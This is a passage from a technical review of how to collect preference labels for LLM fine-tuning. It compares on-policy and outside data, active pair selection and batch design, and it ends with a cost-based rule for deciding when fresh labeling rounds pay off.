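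Keeping the old labels reduces the problem. Wolf and colleagues got much better results when they trained each reward model on the labels from every round rather than only the latest. Theory offers little help in choosing the number of rounds, because Kim and colleagues' proof that two can be enough relies on a sampler that nobody knows how to build for a language model.

An interval measured in updates doesn't transfer well either. On math, 100 updates used 6,400 prompts, and roughly half of such prompts yield no usable pair because the sampled answers are all right or all wrong. That leaves about 3,200 pairs per refresh, which would divide a budget of 12,000 pairs into about four rounds. The 10-update interval on chat used 320 pairs, so the same budget would require 38 rounds. A higher learning rate also makes samples stale sooner because the policy changes faster. A developer could instead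 track the KL divergence between the current policy and the one that generated the last labeled batch, which requires no new labels.

The tolerance for short delays is more likely to carry over. Raters could label one batch while the policy trains on the previous one, so training wouldn't have to stop for them. But if raters take a week to label a batch, the delay is much longer than the single update that Noukhovitch and colleagues tested, and the policy could change a lot in that time.

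These experiments also can't show how long a learned reward model stays accurate. A math checker is as reliable at the end of training as at the start, but Singhal and colleagues saw a fixed reward model's accuracy fall close to chance as the policy improved. If the policy samples at every update and a reward model scores the responses, this loss of accuracy determines when raters need to label again. A small set of gold labels on current responses can detect the loss, but those labels count toward the label budget.

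## When does data from other models do as well or better?

A policy trained on labels of other models' responses can do about as well as one trained on labels of its own responses, and often does better if it starts out weak. Mixing the two kinds of data usually works best. In the comparisons below, models rather than people judged the responses, and most of the policies were trained with DPO.

### The same number of pairs from different writers

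*SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) kept the loss and the number of training pairs fixed and changed only which models wrote the responses. Its main source of pairs from other models was UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts with answers from 17 models, ranging from GPT-4 to much weaker open ones. For the on-policy pairs, the starting model answered the same prompts. The same large reward model picked the winners in both sets of pairs.

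With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the starting model, whether on-policy data or data from other models worked better depended on the task. On-policy pairs gave a higher AlpacaEval 2 win rate on math (by 5.72 points) and coding (by 7.02), but a lower one on creative writing (by 2.85) and personal recommendations (by 3.29). Longer responses didn't explain this pattern. Li and Khashabi had expected on-policy data to help most on questions with a right answer, partly because Chat Arena was the exception in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

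The two open-ended results are weak evidence, though. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts in 16 categories, an average of about 50 each. A win rate near 28% on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 6 points. Testing both policies on the same prompts removes some of that noise, but a 3-point gap could still easily be due to chance.

Over all the prompts, the two sources were nearly tied.

| Starting model | Dataset | Before training | Outside pairs | On-policy pairs | Half of each |
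|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | UltraFeedback | 24.4% | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | HelpSteer2 | 24.4% | 24.8% | 25.1% | 29.1% |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | UltraFeedback | 8.5% | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | HelpSteer2 | 8.5% | 14.7% | 15.3% | 21.1% |

The mixture scored highest in every comparison that used the same number of pairs. Li and Khashabi report an average gain of 6.03 points over the single sources, but that figure matches the average for the Tülu model alone, and the average across both models is about 4.5. The mixture also beat HyPO, Song and colleagues' method, by 1.5 to 2.9 points, so labeled samples from the starting model helped more than a penalty on drift computed without labels.

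The arms may not have used equal numbers of labels. UltraFeedback supplied two responses per prompt, so labeling each outside pair took one comparison. The starting model wrote N responses per prompt, and the reward model kept the best and the worst. Li and Khashabi give N only for a later test, where it was 4. Finding the best and worst of four responses takes about four comparisons. If N was also 4 here, 12,000 human judgments would label 12,000 outside pairs but only about 3,000 on-policy pairs.

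The starting model wrote all of the on-policy responses before training began, so a developer could buy every label in the experiment in advance, including those for the mixture. The near tie therefore concerns who writes the responses, and isn't evidence against collecting labels in rounds as the policy changes.

### Pairing one response from each source

A mixture can also combine the sources within each pair, with one response from the model being trained and one from another model. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from Tülu 3 8B SFT. They collected eight responses to each prompt, four from the starting model and four from other models, and had a language model score each response from 0 to 9. Each arm of the experiment trained on four pairs per prompt, with the same distribution of score gaps.

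The best method paired one on-policy response with each of four responses from other models. Averaged over six benchmarks, it beat pairs made only of other models' responses by 1.38 points and pairs made only of on-policy responses by 2.56, so data from other models alone beat on-policy data alone by 1.18 points. The mixed method used five scored responses per prompt instead of four, but that difference seems too small to explain its lead.

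*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on this starting model's family, describes a similar experiment. Its "strictly on-policy" pairs also contained one response from the starting model and one from an outside model. Adding these pairs to outside data improved average performance. The result supports mixing but isn't evidence for or against pairs in which the policy wrote both responses. In the final recipe, about one in six pairs on prompts reused from fine-tuning included a response from the starting model.

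Mixed pairs worked only when the preferred response could come from either source. He et al. tested two versions in which it always came from the same source, keeping the overall share of on-policy responses the same, and averaged the results across three benchmarks.

| Who wrote the winner and the loser | Average score |
|---|---|
| Either source could write either | 29.4 |
| Starting model always wrote the winner | 23.4 |
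| Outside models always wrote the winner | 15.9 |
| No preference training | 16.9 |

If one source's responses always win, the policy can reduce the loss by learning to tell the sources apart. He et al. suspect the policy learned this shortcut. When the policy's own responses always lose, DPO also keeps lowering the probability of what the policy normally writes. A developer could accidentally cause this by comparing the policy's responses with those of a much stronger outside model, which would win nearly every time.

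Yet Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, trained the same starting model with outside winners and on-policy losers, and it improved. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 12.7 to 37.6 on UltraFeedback prompts. A likely reason for the different outcome is that their losers came from the current policy throughout training. If β is small, the average push against those losers is close to

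$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x) \;=\; \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x) \;=\; 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. What remains is mostly imitation of the winners. Plain fine-tuning on the same winners scored 35.8, almost as much. He and colleagues instead used stored, low-scoring losers, for which the push doesn't cancel. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

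### Is the best answer one the policy already writes?

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to predict when on-policy sampling matters, based on two separate factors. The first is how often the starting model writes responses near the peak of the reward curve, where the best responses lie. The second is how closely the stored data resembles the starting model's output.

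The researchers tested three combinations with artificial rewards that depended only on a response's length. In each, they trained a reward model on stored pairs and used PPO to train the policy against it. They varied how many responses the policy generated before each update, which changed how out of date the samples became.

| Task | Where the best responses lie | Stored data | Did more recent samples help? |
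|---|---|---|---|
| Mode Length | Near the average length, which the starting model often produces | Similar to the starting model's output | Hardly |
| Min Length | As short as possible, which the starting model rarely produces | Similar to the starting model's output | Yes |
| Skew Length | As short as possible | Mostly cut short, unlike the starting model's output | Yes, with larger gaps in reward-model score |

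Even offline imitation of the preferred responses worked about as well as the other methods when the peak lay within the starting model's usual output. When the peak lay outside that range, on-policy sampling helped, and so did losses like DPO's that also make losing responses less likely. Online DPO, which combines the two, performed best on Min Length and Skew Length.

None of these runs collected new gold labels, so they support sampling from the current policy more than labeling its samples. Skew Length even supports using outside data. The starting model would rarely have written very short responses to label, but the stored pairs contained plenty. The reward model learned from those pairs to favor very short responses, and on-policy sampling then moved the policy toward them.

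Tajwar and colleagues didn't test the remaining combination, in which the starting model already writes good responses but the stored responses are unlike them. A developer with a strong new model and an old public dataset may be in that position. In their more realistic test, which used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and simulated human preferences, more recent samples again gave higher gold reward.

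### Outside data first, on-policy data second

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* that the better source can change during training. They ran two rounds of DPO with every combination of outside and on-policy pairs, taking the outside responses from UltraFeedback and labeling both sources with the same preference model.

In the first round, on-policy pairs raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's AlpacaEval 2 score by 9.5 points, compared with 3.1 for outside pairs. Outside pairs did better for Zephyr 7B, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, raising its score by 12.7 points compared with 5.6 for on-policy pairs. Phi-2, a weaker model, barely improved with outside pairs and got worse with on-policy pairs.

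Zephyr's second round is more informative, because the on-policy pairs then came from an already improved policy.

| First round | Second round | Zephyr's final score |
|---|---|---|
| Outside | On-policy | 33.3% |
| Outside | Outside | 23.8% |
| On-policy | Outside | 22.2% |
| On-policy | On-policy | 19.2% |

Existing data worked better for the first round, and fresh labels worked much better for the second. Two rounds of on-policy labels gave the worst result. Kim and colleagues' theory similarly requires a large enough first batch, and stored responses can serve as that batch.

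Sun and colleagues propose a simple test for choosing between on-policy and outside data. A judge compares the policy's responses with the outside ones on a sample of prompts. If the policy wins more than half the comparisons, its own responses should make better training data. The test correctly predicted the first-round results. Llama 3 initially won 62% of its comparisons and did better with on-policy data, while Zephyr won 40%, Phi-2 won 23%, and both did better with outside data. After a first round on outside data, Zephyr won 66%, and on-policy data worked better in the second round. The test failed once, when Zephyr won 58% after an on-policy first round but still improved more with outside data.

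The gain from on-policy pairs is less predictable than the gain from outside pairs. Li and Khashabi used the same outside dataset and benchmark as Sun and colleagues, with a slightly newer Llama. Their gain from outside pairs was 3.5 points, close to the 3.1 that Sun and colleagues found, but their gain from on-policy pairs was only 2.9 points, compared with 9.5. The two studies used different labelers, and how a developer labels and selects on-policy pairs may matter as much as the choice to use them.

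### Better answers, or more varied ones?

Outside data may help because stronger models write better answers than the policy can. Pan and colleagues tested the effect of quality by using a reward model to sort responses to each UltraFeedback prompt into five tiers. When the worst response was always the loser, raising the winner from the second-lowest tier to the highest increased the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. Changing the loser while keeping the best response as the winner moved the score only between 33.6 and 36.5.

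Better winners might help only because they widen the gap between winner and loser, so the experiments tested winner quality and gap size separately. Better winners with about the same gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points, while a wider gap with identical winners added only 0.8 to 1.4. Good outside data also made on-policy data more useful. Mixing in 10% on-policy data raised the score by 4.9 points when the stored winners were good and by 1.9 when they were poor. Increasing the on-policy share to 20% added nothing further.

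Pan and colleagues conclude that the winners' quality effectively sets a ceiling for the policy. Their own formula for the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is less restrictive:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here π_w and π_l are the distributions of winning and losing responses, which the derivation treats as independent. If β is 1 and the losing responses come from the starting model, the formula reduces to π_w, and the policy imitates the winners. But at β = 0.1, the formula raises the ratio π_w/π_l to the tenth power, so a response twice as common among winners as among losers becomes about 1,000 times more likely relative to the others. The policy can therefore show the traits that distinguish winners from losers more strongly than the winners do.

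Experiments with deliberately weak data suggest that data from other models can do as well as online data or better. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trained Tülu 3 8B SFT on pairs of answers from small models, with the winner in each pair coming from a somewhat stronger model than the loser. When Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the winners, the policy scored 0.4 points higher on average than the official Tülu 3 model, whose training data had much better winners. Winners from Llama 3.2 3B raised the policy's accuracy on grade-school math by 5.5 points, although Llama was worse at math than the policy. The method assumes that the stronger model's answer is better, so it needs no preference labels.

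Pairing a larger model's responses with a smaller model's doesn't always work. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that pairs from a single combination of a larger and a smaller Qwen 3 model raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score by less than 0.2 points, while an existing preference mix raised it by 3.2. Because one model wrote every winner and another wrote every loser, the policy may again have learned to recognize which model wrote a response. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training on a public dataset of this kind, in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the winners and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the losers. DPO at first made the trained model less accurate, and helped only after the developers changed training settings specific to the model's architecture.

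Better answers alone weren't enough for *Olmo 3* (2025) either. Its developers used stronger models to write new responses for an older preference dataset, but saw no improvement until they also considered the gap in quality between winner and loser. Pan and colleagues found that this gap had only a small effect, possibly because even their narrowest gaps were clear differences. When every candidate comes from a strong model, the winner and loser may be too similar to provide much training signal.

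The other main possible explanation is variety. Sun and colleagues tested it by having Llama 3 8B Instruct write the outside responses for Zephyr. These were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied, because one model wrote them all. In the first round they raised Zephyr's score by only 5.4 points, less than half as much as UltraFeedback did. In the second round they raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for UltraFeedback. A weak policy seems to need training on varied answers before it can benefit from more refined ones.

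More varied responses don't help if they are worse, however. Li and Khashabi varied the starting model's responses by sampling at higher temperatures or asking for a different answer each time. The reward model scored these responses much lower than the mixture's, and the policies trained on them had win rates of 21% to 27%, compared with 29% for the mixture. Outside models can supply responses that differ from the policy's without being worse.

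*CroCo* (2026) disputes that response quality matters much and attributes its results to the source of the responses instead. On-policy DPO won in 10 of 14 settings for a 9-billion-parameter multilingual model, while pairs written by a 3-billion-parameter model brought gains of at most 1.7 points and often none. But the outside responses all came from one smaller model, so they probably lacked both advantages that outside data had in the other studies.

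### Could the judge simply prefer GPT-4's style?

UltraFeedback contains GPT-4 responses, and AlpacaEval 2 uses a GPT-4 model as its judge. A policy trained on the outside data might win by sounding more like the judge, especially in creative writing, where no answer is right or wrong. Li and Khashabi acknowledge that such judges have biases.

The HelpSteer2 results partly test whether the judge's bias toward GPT-4's style explains these findings, because that dataset's responses come from Nemotron and Mixtral models and from people. Outside pairs from HelpSteer2 did slightly worse than on-policy pairs, so the bias may have helped UltraFeedback a little. The mixture still beat the better single source by 4 to 6 points. It also had the highest average in all four settings on eight benchmarks that don't use a language model as judge, although its lead there was about a point or less. The judge's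 bias could therefore explain the small advantage of outside data on open-ended tasks, but probably not the gain from mixing.

### When existing data is the better purchase

Stored responses help most when the developer's starting model is weak, several better models wrote the responses, and no single source always wins. Zephyr's first round is the clearest example. Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B also did better with pairs from other models in every round Sun and colleagues tried, though both stayed below 10% on AlpacaEval 2. A developer with a weak starting model can save the budget for fresh labels until the model's own responses start to beat the stored ones.

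The same dataset loses value as models improve. The Tülu developers' newer mix beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for their 8B model and 3.3 for their 70B model. They suspect the gap widened because models weaker than their 70B wrote most of UltraFeedback's responses, although the newer mix was also several times larger. When they formed 383,000 pairs from existing responses to the same 64,000 prompts, the policy performed about as well as with 64,000 pairs.

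Existing data is also worth using when it shows a desirable behavior that the starting model almost never produces, as in Skew Length. For math and coding, the evidence favors labeling the policy's own attempts instead. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, suggests this may be because stored comparisons can miss mistakes that appear only when the policy writes the answer.

If the starting model already produces the desired behavior often, it makes little difference whether the labeled responses come from the policy or from other models, and a developer can choose on price. A developer who already owns 12,000 suitable labels on other models' responses would have to buy another 12,000 on the policy's own responses to get a similar result. Buying fewer and adding them to the existing set is probably a better use of the money, since a mixture works better than either source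 alone.

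## Does choosing which pairs to label save as much as collecting fresh samples?

Choosing pairs carefully, called *active selection*, can save as many labels as collecting fresh samples, but less reliably. Generating a response costs far less than paying a person to judge it, so the developer generates many responses, predicts which pair the model would learn most from, and pays for a label on that one. In one simulated test, active selection cut the number of labels needed to about a tenth. In the fullest test with recent models, choosing pairs at random gave a higher win rate than active selection in 17 of 27 comparisons.

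### The same answer twice

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" eight times. Five responses say Canberra in slightly different words, two say Sydney and one says Melbourne. Of the 28 possible pairs, 11 contain the same answer twice. A rater has little reason to prefer "Canberra." to "It's Canberra.", so the developer learns almost nothing from that choice about which answers people want. If pairs are chosen at random, about 39% of the labels go to pairs like this. Avoiding all of them would make each label worth about 1.65 random ones.

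Choosing which pairs to label saves many more labels when good answers are rare. In the earlier example, the starting model wrote the better answer, A, once in 2,000 attempts, so only about 12 of 12,000 random pairs contained both answers. If the model writes 100 responses to each prompt instead of two, A appears for about 4.9% of prompts. A developer who could spot it and pair it with a B would get about 585 informative comparisons from the same 12,000 labels, but would have to generate 1.2 million responses. Updating the policy still helps more in this example, where the first round of training raised the share of informative random pairs to 18%. But selection provides a smaller increase without waiting for a round of labels.

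### How to score a pair

When a reward model gives each response a 50% chance of winning, the two may be equally good, or the model may not have learned which is better. Only the second case is worth a label. To tell them apart, a developer can check how much several networks trained on the same labels disagree, as Asghari and colleagues did in their information-directed arm. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, call this rule infomax. It labels the pair with the highest variance:

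$$s(y,y') = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(P_m(y\succ y')-\bar P(y\succ y')\big)^2$$

P_m is the probability that network m assigns to y winning, and P̄ is the average over all M networks. If four networks all predict 50%, the score is zero. If they predict 90%, 80%, 30% and 20%, the average is 55%, but the score is 0.12.

Infomax can use labels to find out exactly how bad a poor response is. *Double Thompson sampling* avoids this by choosing only responses that have some chance of being the best available. It picks a network at random and takes the response that network scores highest, then repeats this with new random draws until it has a second, different response.

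Other rules need only one model. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, start with the prompts on which a DPO policy's responses are least predictable, then label the pairs with the largest gap between the policy's implicit rewards. They reason that DPO makes its biggest corrections where the policy is confidently wrong.

That reasoning depends on how often the policy is wrong. On a pair with a gap of 3, DPO gives the update a weight of 0.95 if the label contradicts the prediction and 0.05 if it agrees. A pair with no gap always gets 0.5. Confident pairs therefore get more weight on average only if more than half of the confident predictions are wrong. (The size of an update also depends on how different the two responses are, which may favor pairs with large gaps.)

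Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* for the opposite choice, labeling pairs that are nearly tied. Suppose one pair's reward gap lies between 0.5 and 3, and another's lies between −0.2 and 0.4. The first estimate is less precise, but the winner is already clear, so they would label the second pair. Their algorithms needed fewer labels than existing methods on both real and synthetic preference data. But their theory is about predicting the winner of every pair, which isn't the same as producing a better policy.

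A developer can also encourage the policy to write unusual responses in the first place. DEPO, which Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds a bonus for responses unlike those already compared:

$$b(x,y,y') = \gamma\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_{s}\psi_s\psi_s^\top$$

Here ψ is the difference between the two responses' features, which come from the language model's internal representations. V adds up these differences over all past comparisons. The constant γ sets the size of the bonus, and λ keeps V invertible. If λ is 1 and past comparisons have covered one direction 99 times and another never, the bonus is ten times as large in the second direction.

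DEPO adds its bonus to the training objective rather than using it to choose which pair gets labeled. The bonus sits inside a logistic function and changes how strongly training raises a response's probability. A bonus of 2 makes this effect 2.4 times as strong if the policy's implicit reward for the response has fallen to −2, but weaker if the implicit reward is still 0. In practice, DEPO therefore mainly restores the probability of responses that the policy had made unlikely based on little evidence.

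### A tenth of the labels, without updating the generator

Dwaracherla and colleagues kept the model that wrote the responses fixed throughout, which separates the effect of choosing pairs from the effect of a changing generator. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and each selection rule picked two of them to label. A simulated rater built on the larger Gemini Pro chose between the two, but when asked the same question twice, it gave the same answer only about 62% of the time. The final policy generated 100 responses and returned the one its reward model scored highest.

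Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 labels to match the performance of random pairs with 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind. The best rule without uncertainty estimates, which favored responses with high predicted reward, also did worse than double Thompson sampling.

The tenfold figure probably overstates what selection would save against a well-trained offline reward model. Each update used only the latest 3,200 labels, so a run with 3,000 well-chosen labels could reuse all of them, while a run with 30,000 random labels had dropped most of them by the end.

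Part of the gain may also come from the same source as the gain from fresh samples. The final policy returns the best of 100 responses, and random pairs rarely contain one that good. A rule that favors high-scoring responses gets labels on text the final policy would produce, so in effect it collects on-policy data by filtering a fixed model's output instead of retraining the model. The further lead of double Thompson sampling is better evidence that uncertainty estimates help.

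Savings on human labels have been smaller. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) chose pairs based on uncertainty and prompt variety, and needed 33% to 68% fewer labels on two human datasets. This made training about 1.5 to 3 times as data-efficient, though for a model that predicts preferences, not for a policy.

### Smaller gains on top of fresh samples

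The DPO and DEPO experiments test whether selection or exploration still helps when the current policy already writes the responses. Muldrew and colleagues trained models of about a billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the labeler. After each batch of labels, they retrained the starting model on all the labels collected so far. Active selection improved win rates by 1% to 6% on average.

Zhang and colleagues compared DEPO with plain iterative DPO over three rounds. Both methods started from the same Llama 3 8B model. The same reward model labeled the pairs for both and also evaluated the results below.

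| After round | DPO, training-type prompts | DEPO, training-type prompts | DPO, general prompts | DEPO, general prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.4% | 62.6% | 78.1% | 80.2% |
| 2 | 66.6% | 68.9% | 87.1% | 89.5% |
| 3 | 72.5% | 74.1% | 91.2% | 92.8% |

Adding DEPO's bonus to the first two rounds of DPO improved results less than a third round of ordinary DPO did. The bonus gave 39% of the third round's improvement on one set of prompts and 59% on the other. If every round used the same number of labels, the bonus made DPO only about 1.2 to 1.3 times as data-efficient.

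The bonus looks more useful on AlpacaEval 2, which has a different judge. DEPO scored 41.6, compared with 36.1 for DPO and 40.1 for the best earlier bonus method in the comparison. On medium-difficulty programming problems, with test results as labels, DEPO solved 18.8%, compared with 14.5% for DPO. The starting model solved only 3.8% of these problems, so good answers were rare and exploration had more room to improve results.

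### Random choice with recent models

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested Muldrew and colleagues' approach on newer models. They trained four policies with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters using online DPO. The active and random arms had the same prompts, labels per step and number of updates. Each run took 625 steps and, judging by its settings, used about 10,000 labeled pairs. The active arm selected prompts by unpredictability and then pairs by the size of the implicit reward gap.

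The labelers included DeBERTa, a weak reward model; Skywork, a strong open one; Beaver, a safety-focused one; and three versions of GPT-5. The researchers measured each policy's win rate against its starting model and ran seven standard benchmarks to check whether the policy had lost general ability.

Selection brought no consistent gain in win rate. With GPT-5 models as labeler and judge, random choice won every comparison.

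| Labeler and judge | Policy and task | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | Llama 3.2 3B, harmlessness | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | Qwen 3 1.7B, harmlessness | 85.1% | 66.4% |
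| GPT-5 mini | Gemma 2B, harmlessness | 68.5% | 65.1% |

In the first three rows, active selection left the policy's performance about the same as before training. In the other three, it did slightly better on the general benchmarks, by up to 1.1 points, possibly because those policies had changed less.

Several of active selection's largest wins came from settings where training had gone badly wrong. In one run with Gemma 2B and Beaver, the policy's average response length fell from 206 characters to zero, yet Beaver still rated its responses above the starting model's more than 70% of the time. On harmlessness with this model and labeler, random choice lowered benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points on average, while active selection left it unchanged. Oh and colleagues suggest that selection may make fragile training more stable. On instruction following with Llama and DeBERTa, however, active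 selection lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on average, while random choice raised it by 1.1.

Oh and colleagues attribute the overall result to the strength of modern models. If the policy already knows how to write good responses, training mostly changes its style, and random samples from it already contain useful contrasts. That would explain a tie, but not why selection lost to random choice with all three GPT-5 labelers. Those losses suggest that this particular selection rule, the only one they tested, picked worse training data.

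The active arm also took about 181 seconds per query, compared with 9 for the random arm. The extra time would be reasonable if it saved expert labels, but here it saved none.

### Designing the whole batch in advance

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose every pair before collecting any labels. The starting model writes a pool of responses to each prompt. The researchers describe each possible pair by the difference between the model's internal representations of the two responses, which is close to zero for near-duplicates. An optimizer then assigns each pair a selection probability, and the developer draws the required number of pairs and sends them to raters in one batch.

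The design D minimizes

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{-1}\big), \qquad \Sigma_D = \mathbb{E}_{e\sim D}\big(g_e g_e^\top\big)$$

where g_e is the difference for pair e, multiplied by β. The matrix Σ_D measures how well the chosen pairs cover each direction in which responses can differ, and I measures how much an error in each direction would harm the policy. (The inverse covers only directions that comparisons can reveal.)

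Suppose there are two directions, and errors in the first count nine times as much as errors in the second. If a share p of the labels goes to pairs that differ in the first direction, the formula becomes 9/p + 1/(1 − p), leaving out β. If random pairs put only 5% of labels there, the formula gives 181, while the best share, 75%, gives 16. Han and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, the policy's shortfall is proportional to this value divided by the number of labels, up to constants. Random pairs would therefore need about 11 times as many labels as the best split to reach the same shortfall. If random pairs already split evenly between the directions, they would need only 1.25 times as many.

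The ideal design depends on the policy the developer is trying to reach, which nobody knows in advance. Han and colleagues use the starting model instead, and their guarantee is weaker the further the target policy is from that model. In simulations with known rewards, their design did nearly as well as the ideal one. Choosing responses in proportion to the starting model's probabilities did poorly and, in the simpler simulation, hardly improved with more labels.

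GPT-2 Large, one of two language models tested, learned to write positive film reviews from 175 labels. The researchers either chose 175 of 1,000 prompts, each with one pair of responses, or generated eight responses to each of 175 prompts and chose one of the 28 possible pairs for each prompt. Both designs gave a better balance of reward and KL divergence than taking the first prompts or responses available.

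For the chat test, they chose 80,400 or 96,480 pairs from Anthropic's 160,800 human-labeled comparisons and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on them. GPT-4.1 compared each trained model's responses with the responses people had preferred in the dataset. The model trained on the designed set had the higher win rate at both budgets and all three sampling temperatures. The researchers plot these gains but don't calculate how many labels they would save.

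Choosing which pairs to label from an existing pool of responses is the strongest case for replacing some labeling rounds with careful planning. The developer can check all the labels before training and doesn't have to wait for raters between updates. The method resembles the designed sampler in Kim and colleagues' theory but is more practical, because it selects from responses a model has already written. But it can't select a response that isn't in the pool, and a pool from the starting model will rarely contain the responses that later rounds would produce.

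The chat test doesn't fully address this limit, because Bai and colleagues had collected part of its pool from improved policies, not a starting model. The comparison set was also the first pairs in the file, not a random sample. If the file groups pairs by source, the designed set may have had a better mix of sources, including more responses from better models.

### Why the results differ

The number and variety of candidates explain part of the disagreement. With 100 responses per prompt, Dwaracherla and colleagues' rules could choose among 4,950 pairs. Muldrew and colleagues' method generates one pair per prompt, so it can choose only which prompts to label. In the two-direction example, likewise, the gain from choosing pairs is large when random pairs neglect an important difference and small when they already cover it. A stronger policy should reduce this gain on familiar tasks, as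 Oh and colleagues argue, but perhaps not on hard programming problems that it rarely solves.

Label noise affects some selection rules more than others. Suppose a policy's confident predictions are right 95% of the time and raters make mistakes on 10% of pairs. About two thirds of the labels that contradict those predictions would be rater errors, so a rule that selects the policy's confident mistakes would train it heavily on those errors. Muldrew and colleagues chose GPT-4 as the labeler partly because it repeated its own judgments over 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for GPT-3.5. Rules that choose pairs with close scores have a different problem, because one model's score gap doesn't show whether the responses are equally good or the model can't tell which is better. That may be why random selection did about as well as choosing close scores in D2PO. Noise is a less likely explanation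 for Oh and colleagues' results, since random selection did better even with GPT-5 as the labeler.

Dwaracherla and colleagues used the same simulator to label pairs and to measure win rates, which can be very misleading, as the collapsed Gemma policy shows. DEPO's gains on AlpacaEval 2 and on programming tests are more convincing because those benchmarks aren't scored by the reward model that supplied its chat labels.

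Researchers still disagree about whether to label near-ties or confident predictions. Oh and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether an ensemble rule would beat random choice with recent models. None of these studies compared a designed batch with several rounds of fresh labels using the same number of labels. A direct test would compare four ways to use 12,000 labels, with random or designed pairs labeled in one batch or in four rounds.

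## How do developers decide whether fresh labels are worth paying for?

Fresh labels are worth paying for when the labels they save would cost more than the extra rounds. If offline training needs 20,000 labels at $5 each, a method that halves that number saves $50,000, so five extra rounds are worthwhile if each costs less than $10,000. Developers seldom know in advance how many labels they would save, so they rely on warning signs and small trials. Several companies say they refresh their data often, but they give technical reasons and don't publish the cost of a round.

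### A break-even rule

Suppose offline training needs N labels at c dollars each. Fresh labeling has a data-efficiency gain of g, so it reaches the same performance with N/g labels. It also adds E rounds after the first, and each one costs F for everything except the labels, such as showing the new model to raters, checking their work, and retraining. Fresh labeling is cheaper when

$$\frac{cN}{g} + EF < cN, \qquad \text{which is the same as} \qquad cN\left(1-\frac{1}{g}\right) > EF$$

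The table assumes that c is $5, N is 20,000 and E is 5.

| Data-efficiency gain | Fresh labels needed | Saved on labels | Break-even cost per extra round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 16,667 | $16,667 | About $3,300 |
| 2 | 10,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| 10 | 2,000 | $90,000 | $18,000 |

The break-even cost can't exceed $20,000, the whole offline label bill divided by five, however large the gain. Raising the gain from twofold to tenfold adds only $8,000 per round to the break-even cost. For this developer, whether the gain is 1.2 or 2 matters more than whether the tenfold gain from simulation would carry over to human raters.

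Applying the rule to all five extra rounds together can also make a developer miss a better plan with fewer rounds. Suppose one extra round gives a gain of 1.6 and five give a gain of 2. If each round costs $5,000, all five together pass the test, with a net saving of $25,000. But the first extra round alone saves $37,500 on labels, or $32,500 after its own cost. The other four save only $12,500 more on labels and cost $20,000. A developer should therefore apply the rule to each added round, particularly since one extra round produced about half the total improvement or more in the BPO experiments.

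The price of a label matters as much as the gain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of $2 to $5 per human comparison and says an AI judge costs about a tenth as much. If the price falls from $5 to 50 cents a label, the break-even cost for a twofold gain drops from $10,000 to $1,000 per round. But an AI judge also makes each round cheaper, because nobody has to wait for raters.

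Better annotation tools can also lower the price of fresh labels. In the *onPanda* trial, annotators who corrected a model's responses at particular tokens produced 7.43 preference pairs per prompt, compared with 6 from ranking four responses. Pairs from one prompt overlap heavily, so the difference in information may be larger or smaller than the difference in counts.

### What the rule leaves out

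The rule assumes that old and fresh labels cost the same, but fresh pairs come from an improved policy and are harder to judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends using three annotators per pair and discarding pairs with less than 70% agreement, which means keeping only unanimous pairs. Stiennon and colleagues' study implies that each annotator is right 89% of the time on easier pairs and 77% on harder ones. At those rates, all three would agree on 71% of the easier pairs but only 47% of the harder ones. A usable fresh label would then cost about 1.5 times as much as an old one, and the break-even cost for a twofold gain would fall from $10,000 to about $4,900.

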